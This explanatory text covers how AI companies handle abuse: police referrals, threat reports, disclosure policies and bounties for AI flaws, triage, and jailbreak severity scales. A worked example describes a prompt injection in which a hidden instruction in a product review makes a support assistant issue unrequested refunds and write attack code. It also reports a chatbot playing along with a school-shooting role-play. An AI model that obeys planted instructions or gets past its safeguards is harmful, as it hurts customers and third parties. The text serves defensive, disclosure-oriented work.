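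The police may also have information that the company lacks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, officers knew of Van Rootselaar's history of mental health problems and had once removed guns from her home, which were later returned. Several days of chats about gun violence would have looked more alarming to someone who knew this history than they did to OpenAI. The same facts can also suggest that a report would not have helped, since the police already had serious warnings and the attack still happened. Nobody can know whether another warning would have changed the outcome.

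One reason to set a higher threshold is that attackers are so rare that even an extremely accurate process would mostly select innocent people. Suppose 10 of every 100 million users are planning an attack, and a company's whole process, including human review, finds 9 of them and wrongly selects only one innocent user in 100,000. The police would receive 1,009 names, with about 111 innocent people for each real attacker. Some of those innocent people would be teenagers with violent fantasies and no plan, and some would be writing fiction.

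Mint describes a hard case in which a Texas teenager role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and photos of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral, and the employees who spoke to the Journal know of no violence by him since. That doesn't show the decision was right, because most users like him will never attack anyone, and both supporters and opponents of a referral would expect a peaceful outcome in any one case.

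Privacy is the other main objection. People who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot, or anyone, about violent thoughts they want help with. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in The Straits Times against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

A referral can seriously harm a user before anyone establishes guilt. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is serious.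 In the Texas case, ChatGPT reportedly played along for hours and suggested where to enter the building, so a reader would need both sides to tell which ideas came from the boy.

On balance, OpenAI's 2025 threshold looks too high. Someone planning a shooting has no reason to tell a chatbot the date, so a rule that requires a target, means and timing will miss people who already alarm trained reviewers. It is much harder to judge how far to lower the threshold. OpenAI credits its referrals with disrupting violent plots, but Rijo points out that it hasn't disclosed how many led to arrests or charges, or which countries received them. Two hundred referrals would be a great success if they stopped ten attacks, but if they stopped none, they would only have frightened many families.

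Companies can take steps short of contacting the police, such as alerting a user's parents. OpenAI alerts parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that the company plans to alert them when it pauses an account too. The same article cites findings by the non-profit Common Sense Media that ChatGPT's alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or never. Parental alerts also don't help when the user is an adult who lives alone or a teenager whose target is a parent.

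The decision is simpler for child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI must report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearing house for January to June 2026. Reviewers of that material judge what a file contains, while those reviewing violent chats have to predict what a person will do. Companies largely write their own rules for when to act on such predictions.

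The retailer will rarely face such threats, which is a reason to write its rule for them in advance. The rule should name who decides outside working hours, and require a call to the emergency services when a user threatens a named person and the threat sounds immediate. Staff should save the whole session, including the assistant's replies, and record why they did or didn't call.

### What published threat reports count

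Model providers also publish accounts of the abuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described banned ChatGPT accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The operators hid their Russian origins. Their website contained copied and misattributed academic work, along with a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. Investigators started with some AI-generated social media posts and traced them to the website, much as the retailer's analyst traced odd refunds to a planted review. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

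Fraud cases are closer to the retailer's problems. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises a February report from OpenAI that included Operation Date Bait, a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia. People using a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, along with one API customer, used the models to write advertisements for a fake dating service. The men who responded moved to Telegram, where the scammers led them through "missions" that required larger and larger payments. The scammers also used the models to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and to write status reports with a projected payout for each victim. In internal messages, they claimed hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures.

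Such cases help other defenders. A company that reads about Date Bait can search its own logs for staged payments or payout forecasts. But the reports can't show how much abuse exists, because they cover only what the provider detected and chose to publish. If a provider bans 100 operations this year after 50 last year, abuse may have doubled. It is equally possible that 200 operations were active each year and the provider detected 25% of them last year and 50% this year. Similarly, a report with few cases could mean that there was little abuse or that the provider missed most of it.

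The cases also over-represent abusers who made mistakes, such as posting identical text from several accounts. More careful groups may never appear in any report. Wrongly banned accounts don't appear either, because case studies describe abuse.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful figures would be the results of planted tests, the share of appeals that succeeded, and what police found when they followed up referrals.

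## Deciding what outside researchers may test and report

Suppose a researcher suspects that the retailer's assistant will obey instructions hidden in a product review. Before she tests this, she needs to know where to report a flaw and whether the retailer might ban or sue her for testing. A company answers these questions in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is usually a single web page.

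Many AI companies have no such page. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in a policy. These figures come from the January 2026 revision, which tracks policy changes up to August 2025. The sample leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, as the retailer does. A preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggested that they had not yet begun addressing AI flaws in their policies.

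### Giving researchers somewhere to write

The contact point is the easiest part of the policy to set up. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach someone who can fix the problem. The retailer's ordinary support channel would be a bad choice because the assistant with the flaw answers the messages sent there.

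Researchers also need to find the address. Many look for security.txt, a plain text file that a company puts in a standard place on its website. Anthropic's file contains links to a report form and the policy, a preferred language and an expiry date. OpenAI's file adds a key for encrypting reports and a link to a page that thanks past reporters. The expiry date helps researchers tell whether anyone still maintains the file, so someone at the retailer should set a reminder to renew it.

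### Choosing which systems and flaws to cover

The policy should name the systems researchers may test. For the retailer, these are the website, the app, the assistant and the tools the assistant calls. The retailer has no right to invite attacks on its payment company or its carriers. NCSC also excludes third-party systems from its policy.

It is harder to decide whether the retailer's policy should cover the model. A researcher who sees the assistant follow instructions in a review can't tell whether the retailer's code or the provider's model is at fault, and she may not know which model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that application developers either forward relevant reports to the provider or name the AI services they use and direct researchers to those companies' policies. Forwarding is better for the retailer because it may need to change its own code as well, and a volunteer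 who has to start again with another company may give up.

Next the retailer has to decide which flaws it wants to hear about. The table shows how often the policies in the study accepted or excluded some of the AI flaws they mentioned.

| Flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
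| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are so small that if one of the eight companies that exclude jailbreaks began accepting them, the acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 36%. Piao and colleagues give the hallucination figure as 17%, although one policy in seven is 14%.

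Companies accepted AI flaws most readily when they defined them as familiar security failures, and least readily when they defined them by the model's output. A researcher's wording could therefore affect whether her report counts. For example, if she reports that the assistant followed a hidden instruction, she is describing a prompt injection, which four policies exclude. She could instead report that the same flaw lets a stranger trigger refunds on other people's orders, which is an authorisation failure that no policy in the study excludes.

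The companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of real impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, five said reports were hard to reproduce, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

The retailer shouldn't simply copy these exclusions. If a researcher reported that its assistant repeatedly gave customers the wrong returns deadline, most of these companies would call it a hallucination and close the report. But a customer who relied on the answer could lose the price of a kettle, and the retailer could probably fix the problem in an afternoon.

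Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups by their approach to AI flaws:

- Proactive (46 companies): they mention AI flaws and tell researchers what to do about them. Nine actively encourage such reports, 29 add AI to an ordinary policy, and eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel.
- Silent (115 companies): they accept vulnerability reports but do not mention AI flaws in their own policies.
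- Restrictive (103 companies): they refuse reports about AI or have no reporting channel.

Of the 103 companies labeled "restrictive," 96 had no reporting channel and only seven refused AI reports outright, so the label makes them sound more hostile than they are. Even a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy and still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. But a researcher couldn't have known in advance that Cursor would take the report seriously.

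### Whether to accept jailbreaks

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reporting programme. It argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. It also says fixes require long-term work across several disciplines, so users should report bad outputs through the product.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points out that staff who can't reproduce a reported output don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the output appears about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, staff who try 100 times still have a 37% chance of never seeing the output.

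These arguments work well for minor jailbreaks. Someone who gets the retailer's assistant to write a rude poem has hurt nobody, and offering bounties for such jailbreaks would bring in a great many reports. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is much weaker when the jailbreak produces instructions for a chemical weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the assistant.

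In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying two alternative ways to report a jailbreak to Google. They could label an answer as unsafe with the thumbs-down button, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the complaint. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, where it warns that a submission may lead to no action. Neither route has a place to explain how the jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know to block it.

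In its bounty policy, xAI (now SpaceXAI) directs reports about model behaviour to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

One unanswered email doesn't establish how often the company ignores reports, but any company should have answered this report. The finding about Google's forms is stronger, because anyone can check what the forms ask for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work on testing models, so they would benefit from better programmes. They suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that it explains any particular failure to respond.

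They also dispute Google's claim about long-term work, noting that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. Both sides could be right, since a company may block one method this week and still have no way to stop people from finding others.

Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they linked to companies in the sample, but that only 5% of companies accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. They recommend that companies at least track these problems through a safety reporting channel and by monitoring use, though they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

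The dispute is easier to settle if a company decides separately which reports it will read and which it will pay for. A company can reasonably decline to pay for jailbreaks when it can't say what a fix would look like. Refusing to read a detailed report about a dangerous jailbreak is hard to defend, because the company loses the information and the finder may post the method online.

Anthropic's bounty policy on HackerOne excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic provides an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the private programmes have nowhere safe to report weapons-related jailbreaks, though they may still be right about the legal risk.

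### Setting rules for testing and data

Researchers need permission to test enough to prove a flaw, with limits that protect everyone else. Anthropic's bounty rules are a useful model. Researchers may exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to show that it exists. They may not attack other people's accounts, deceive staff, disrupt the service or demand payment as a condition of reporting. If they accidentally find someone else's data, they must tell Anthropic and may not keep a copy.

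Anthropic also requires researchers to register with an email alias from HackerOne and add their HackerOne username to each request. The retailer could use a similar marker to recognise test traffic before its fraud team suspends anyone. A thief could copy the marker, so staff should check it against the list of registered testers, and it should not switch off any safeguards.

Prompt injection needs an extra rule. To test whether the assistant obeys instructions in reviews, a researcher has to post a review containing some, and while it is online the assistant may read it in a real customer's session. The retailer can prevent this with a test product page that only registered test accounts can see and test orders that move no money. Other companies already offer researchers similar help. Skyscanner, a travel search company, publishes an example query for testing AI bias, and Anthropic gives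 members of its jailbreak programme free access to a model for testing.

The testing limit should be high enough for researchers to repeat an attack many times. An injection that works in 5 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, so a researcher may need 50 attempts or more to give a useful figure. A limit of 200 messages a day would allow this and cost the retailer very little.

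OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule keeps the number of reports manageable, but the retailer shouldn't copy it. A planted review that worked only 10% of the time would still trigger about 100 refunds if the assistant read it in 1,000 sessions. The retailer should ask how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded, without requiring a minimum success rate.

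### Safe harbour and its limits

Good security testing often breaks a company's terms of use. The kettle researcher asks for a refund she isn't owed, and someone checking a model's safeguards has to ask for things its provider forbids. Either could face a ban or a lawsuit. In the United States, a company might also accuse them of unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. The terms can be narrow: Anthropic promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, but it alone decides who qualifies, and the clause doesn't mention account bans. Because Anthropic's bounty excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who reports one can't be sure the promise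 protects her.

A company can protect research that it won't pay for. In a 2024 version of its bounty terms, OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour from rewards but extended its safe harbour to people who studied them within the rules.

In 2025, Longpre and Appel called for companies to run reporting programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and include a safe harbour. They also proposed standard report forms, shared rules of engagement that limit how researchers may test, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected. Shared rules would help with the problem of sole discretion, because a researcher accused of bad faith by a company could point to a public standard that she had followed. But the proposal depends on companies choosing to adopt it, and the least responsive ones have little reason to.

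Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. The retailer can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a customer from suing a researcher who has seen the customer's address. It also can't waive its payment company's rights. A researcher in another country may face different laws.

The researcher's test messages look like ordinary abuse to the model provider, which could block the whole application if it receives enough of them. The retailer should therefore ask the provider whether the contract allows outside testing before inviting anyone to test.

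### Who may join existing programmes and what they pay

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes with different rules.

| Programme | Who may join | What counts | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | The public | Security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products | Up to $100,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around bans and other account controls | Up to $7,500 |
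| OpenAI's private campaigns | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Jailbreaks for a particular kind of harm | Up to $25,000 in the 2025 GPT-5 campaign |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | The public, except people under US sanctions | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Varies, with $100 possible for a report that only improves documentation |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Up to $35,000 |
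| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | The public | Jailbreaks that get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Nothing |

The Safety Bug Bounty comes closest to the retailer's problem. OpenAI (2026) opened it in March for issues that create a real risk of abuse but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers cases where an attacker's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a researcher who picks the wrong one shouldn't lose her claim.

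Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, put the top safety reward at $7,500, far less than the top rewards for security vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that a researcher can now earn $30,000 before bonuses for a critical security vulnerability in OpenAI's core products, after an increase in November. For vulnerabilities rated medium, high or critical, the middle of the reward range is now, on average, over four times as high as before. Exceptional findings can still earn $100,000, the maximum since March 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000.

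The figure of $172,000 includes every bonus. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for testing a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The published total of $171,925 implies another 1.15 for the highest loyalty level:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives another of OpenAI's examples, in which the reward for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is a $30,000 base reward increased by the same three multipliers. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an older feature would get at most $34,500, even with an excellent report. That is still a large increase, but most researchers should not expect the headline figure.

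Anthropic runs two jailbreak programmes with very different terms. Researchers must apply to the biological programme and agree to confidentiality, but can earn up to $35,000. The cyber programme accepts submissions from anyone but doesn't pay for them. Anthropic opened it after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5, days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the cyber programme's more open terms more than the severity of the risk does.

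The cyber channel is also narrow. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or scams that involve no malware, so a jailbreak that helped someone write fake refund claims probably wouldn't count. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count either, because Anthropic publishes those prompts.

Google, Microsoft and Meta all invite reports of some AI flaws. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, listed prompt attacks, extraction of training data and model theft among the flaws that Google accepted, and described Meta's programme as limited to privacy and security problems. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI vulnerabilities. It changed its AI rules more often than any other company Piao and colleagues followed, mostly to adjust rewards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave confirm that jailbreaks remained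 outside the programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in August 2026.

Across the industry, bounty programs don't usually pay less for AI flaws than for conventional vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues found 33 programs that publish prices for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices for both, nine paid more than usual for AI flaws, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI flaw than its maximum for a conventional vulnerability.

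The retailer has more in common with Adobe, which adds AI to existing products and offers up to $15,000 for critical vulnerabilities in its AI features. The retailer could start paying for reports later, once it knows how many arrive and how long they take to check. Anthropic made that change in May 2026, when it closed its unpaid programme and directed researchers to its bounty programme.

### A short policy for the support assistant

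The retailer's policy can fit on one page. The wording below is a starting point, and a lawyer should check it against local law and the retailer's contracts.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Contact | Write to the security address in our security.txt file. Please don't report vulnerabilities through the support assistant. |
| Systems | You may test our website, our app, the support assistant and the tools it uses. Please don't test our suppliers' systems. If a flaw in the assistant comes from the AI model, tell us and we will inform the model's provider. |
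| Flaws | Tell us if the assistant issues refunds nobody requested, reveals another person's information, follows instructions hidden in reviews, or repeatedly misstates customers' rights. We also accept jailbreaks that produce dangerous information. We don't need reports of rude or off-topic replies. |
| Testing | Register with us first, and use the test accounts, orders and product page we give you. Send no more than 200 messages a day, and stop once you have enough evidence to show the flaw and how often it occurs. |
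| Data | If you see another person's information, stop testing and tell us. Don't copy it or include it in your report. |
| Safe harbour | If you follow these rules in good faith, we won't sue you, report you to the police or close your account because of your testing. We can't make this promise for other companies or the authorities. |
| Response | A member of staff will reply within three working days. Within ten, we will tell you whether we have confirmed the flaw or need more time. |
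| Reward | We don't pay for reports. We will credit you by name if you wish, and agree with you on when to publish. |

The ban on police reports applies only to people who follow the rules, so the retailer can still act against fraud. Requiring registration leaves out people who find a flaw by accident while shopping. The retailer should read their reports too, and shouldn't punish them for not registering first.

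The policy should promise response times that staff can meet even in the week before Christmas. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Among the policies Piao and colleagues studied, 65% of those that mentioned AI included a commitment on response, compared with 31% of the others.

### Preparing before inviting reports

In their joint guidance, *From bugs to bypasses*, the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute broadly welcome programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards, paid or unpaid, as a way to keep those safeguards effective after release. But they warn that running one doesn't automatically make a model safer, and that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work.

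Their main warning is that a company should have sound security practices and a working process for handling vulnerabilities before it invites reports about safeguards. Otherwise, according to Professional Security's account of the advice, staff may mishandle the reports. A researcher who explains a serious flaw to someone who doesn't understand it, then hears nothing for two months, is worse off than if she had never found an address for reporting it.

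According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the guidance also recommends a clear definition of success, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. For example, an application can give each conversation a unique ID and a share button. The retailer already records session IDs, so it only needs to show them to users. A researcher could then send the ID, and an engineer could open the exact session.

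The internal review saves the most time. If the retailer's engineers already know that the assistant follows instructions in reviews, they should fix what they can before launch, or a dozen volunteers will report the same thing. Anthropic handles a similar situation by telling researchers in its bounty policy that it is preparing a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompts, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covers them.

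The guidance leaves several questions open, including how to judge a bypass when nobody knows where people will use the model. The retailer can judge one more easily because it knows exactly what its assistant can do. It can test its readiness by having an employee send a realistic report to the new address on a Friday evening, without warning the security team, and seeing who answers and when.

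## Receiving reports and rating their severity

The researcher who suspected that the retailer's assistant obeys instructions in product reviews has now tested her suspicion. On a test page the retailer gave her, she posted a review containing a hidden instruction, then asked the assistant an ordinary question about the product. In 4 of 20 sessions, the assistant issued a refund she hadn't requested. She also typed similar wording directly into the chat, and the assistant wrote attack code for an old, well-documented software bug, which it should have refused to do.

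Her report (a made-up example, like the retailer) goes through triage, in which staff check incoming reports and decide which to deal with first. They acknowledge the report, reproduce the flaw, find the component that causes it, rate the severity and assign the repair.

### Acknowledging the report

The first reply needs only a case number, a staff member's name and the date of the next message. It shouldn't say whether the report is valid, because nobody has checked yet.

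A report can be urgent before anyone has reproduced it if somebody is already exploiting the flaw or if the details are already public. The retailer can check for exploitation by searching its logs for unrequested refunds. Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the details are public to set priorities, but only two of the 12 reporting systems in the survey included a question about it. If the researcher posted her wording online an hour ago, the retailer should start work the same day.

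### Designing the form

A long form gives staff more information, but some people will give up before they finish it. Form length varied widely across the 12 systems. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounty programmes, had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. The researchers counted 11 kinds of information in the short form and 19 in the long one, so the 46 extra fields added only eight kinds of information.

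Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity protects someone who fears a lawsuit or retaliation from her employer, but it also keeps staff from asking how she got the result. The retailer could make contact details optional and explain why providing them helps.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations before settling on a design for FLARE-AI. People who file reports wanted few required fields, while people who receive them wanted detail. FLARE-AI requires only six fields but offers up to 30, and it shows each reporter only the relevant ones. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

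- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A shopper reporting a wrong returns deadline would answer no to the second question and never see the fields about attackers. The form also has an "unknown" option for the model, because a shopper can't tell which model a chatbot runs on.

The reporter can download the completed report or send it to several recipients at once, choosing from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The software suggests recipients based on the system she names. It also produces a machine-readable version, so nobody has to retype the report.

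FLARE-AI's design is sensible, but its benefits are unproven. Security researchers tried early prototypes on flaws they had already found, which helped fix confusing questions. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage.

The retailer needs less than FLARE-AI collects. This is what its form should ask for, with the researcher's answers.

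| What to record | The researcher's entry | Why staff need it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model unknown; IDs of all 20 sessions | The logs show which model and system prompt each session used |
| Access route | Support assistant on the website | The app may have different safeguards |
| Settings | English, signed in, new session each time | Any of these can change the result |
| Tries and successes | 20 tries, 4 refunds | Staff can work out how many tries they need |
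| Expected behaviour | No refund without a request | Staff may disagree about what counts as a flaw |
| Publication | Nothing public yet | A public flaw is more urgent |

Someone testing a model directly through a provider's interface should also record the exact model version and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the reporter's location too, because different laws may apply.

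### When the evidence is illegal to send

Good evidence usually consists of screenshots and full outputs. But if a model has produced child sexual abuse material, saving or sending the output can be a crime, even when the image is synthetic and the reporter means well. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, gave guidance on this.

FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs the person to specialised authorities. Child safety experts recommended that the person file two reports. The person would send a detailed one to an authority such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that authority's instructions. The developer would get a sanitised one that names the affected model and states that a risk exists, but leaves out the prompt and the image. Some experts would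 also remove the free-text box, because even a detailed description might count as distributing illegal material.

The retailer should put this warning above the upload button so that people see it before they attach anything. It should also have a rule that an employee who opens an illegal attachment stops and calls the company's lawyer, because forwarding it to colleagues for advice makes the problem worse.

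### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

If an attack works one time in five, an engineer who tries it three times has a 51% chance of seeing nothing. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the success rate. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Success rate | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw once |
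|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If the researcher's attack really works 20% of the time, 14 tries give an engineer a 95% chance of reproducing it. But 4 successes in 20 tries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. At 6%, an engineer who stopped after 14 tries would miss the flaw 42% of the time, and she would need 49 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. It makes sense to plan for the low end, since a script can run 50 sessions quickly.

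The formula works only if the tries are independent. Each try needs a new session, because an earlier refusal in the conversation may make the model more likely to refuse again. The engineer should also use the same temperature setting as the live assistant. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same output each time, so 50 tries reveal little more than one.

Suppose she gets 7 refunds in 50 tries, or 14%. That fits the researcher's figure and confirms the flaw.

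If she had seen no refunds in 50 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, and the assistant might have changed since the researcher's tests. She should compare the model and prompt versions in the researcher's session logs with the current ones before closing the case. Writing "no refunds in 50 tries on the current version" would also help the researcher more than writing "invalid".

### Finding the component responsible

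A refund involves the retailer's instructions, the provider's model, the review text and the code that pays it. To find out which is at fault, the engineer changes one at a time and runs another 50 tries.

| Change | Refunds requested or paid | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 50 | The flaw is real |
| Remove the instruction from the review | 0 of 50 | The instruction causes the refunds |
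| Remove the retailer's system prompt | 8 of 50 | The model follows planted text even without the retailer's instructions |
| Add a warning to the system prompt that reviews aren't instructions | 3 of 50 | The warning may help |
| Call the refund function directly, with no click from a customer | 50 of 50 | The retailer's code never checks for consent |

The drop from 7 to 3 could easily be chance. She would need more than 200 tries of each version to reliably tell a 14% rate from a 6% rate. The last row doesn't have this problem because the refund code is ordinary software that does the same thing every time.

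The provider's model and the retailer's code are therefore both responsible, because the model follows instructions it finds in a review and the code pays refunds without checking that the customer wants one. The attack code is mainly the provider's problem because the model's own safeguards failed.

### Three scales for rating jailbreaks

Companies often rate vulnerabilities in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a number from 0 to 10. Three newer scales are meant to do the same for jailbreaks.

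Anthropic published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) in July 2026, after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. It uses four axes to score jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools. Breadth is how many different attacks it helps with. Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

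If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise, the total of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic may raise the resulting level, for example if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with another open flaw, but it may not lower it.

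The baseline for capability gain changes over time. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious bug in widely used logging software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the bug, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and an SQL injection (a common database attack) of the kind found in tutorials is rated CJS-0.

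The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework also covers cyberattacks. Its four components, each scored from 0 to 3, closely resemble Anthropic's axes.

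| Axis | Anthropic's draft, lowest to highest | The Forum's framework, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools, up to expert-level output with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing tools, up to the abilities of a model with no safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | A single vulnerability, up to many kinds of attack | One action or target, up to at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
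| Ease of use | Skilled prompting and many retries, up to success within a try or two | An expert has to steer it, up to a novice running an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work or a confidential report, up to public knowledge | Heavy spending or special access, up to a technique anyone can look up |

The Forum combines the first two components into a severity score and the last two into a likelihood score, then adds the two scores to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how much the other scores count. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but the company should handle it under its normal policies.

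The researcher's attack code scores zero for capability gain on both scales, because anyone can download working code for such an old bug. If her wording made the assistant find serious bugs that no other available model could, the gain would be high. Under Anthropic's draft, the wording's discoverability score would be zero while she kept it confidential and the maximum once she posted it online.

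The third scale comes from 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* covers any forbidden content and uses a weighted sum:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *S* + 0.3 × *Q*)

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models are affected, *M* is the share of tested models and *S* is the share of tested subjects, such as illegal drugs or copyrighted text. *Q* is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average quality of 80%:

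1.5 (companies) + 1.05 (models) + 2 (subjects) + 2.4 (quality) = 6.95

Suppose the researcher tries her wording on other companies' models and gets attack code and copyrighted text but no drug recipes. Her jailbreak then scores 6.95 out of 10 with 0DIN's formula and nothing on the other two scales.

### What the scales leave out

0DIN's formula is a reasonable measure of how widely a jailbreak works, but a poor guide to how much harm it could do. It has no term for what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak or for how often the jailbreak works, and it gives no extra weight to dangerous subjects. If a jailbreak got perfect nerve-agent instructions out of one of the ten models and worked for nothing else, *S* would be zero under 0DIN's rules and the score would be 3.65. The researcher's mixture of old attack code and copied novels would rank well above it.

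The other two scales do take existing tools into account, but they cover only cyberattacks. Neither can yet rate a jailbreak for biological weapons.

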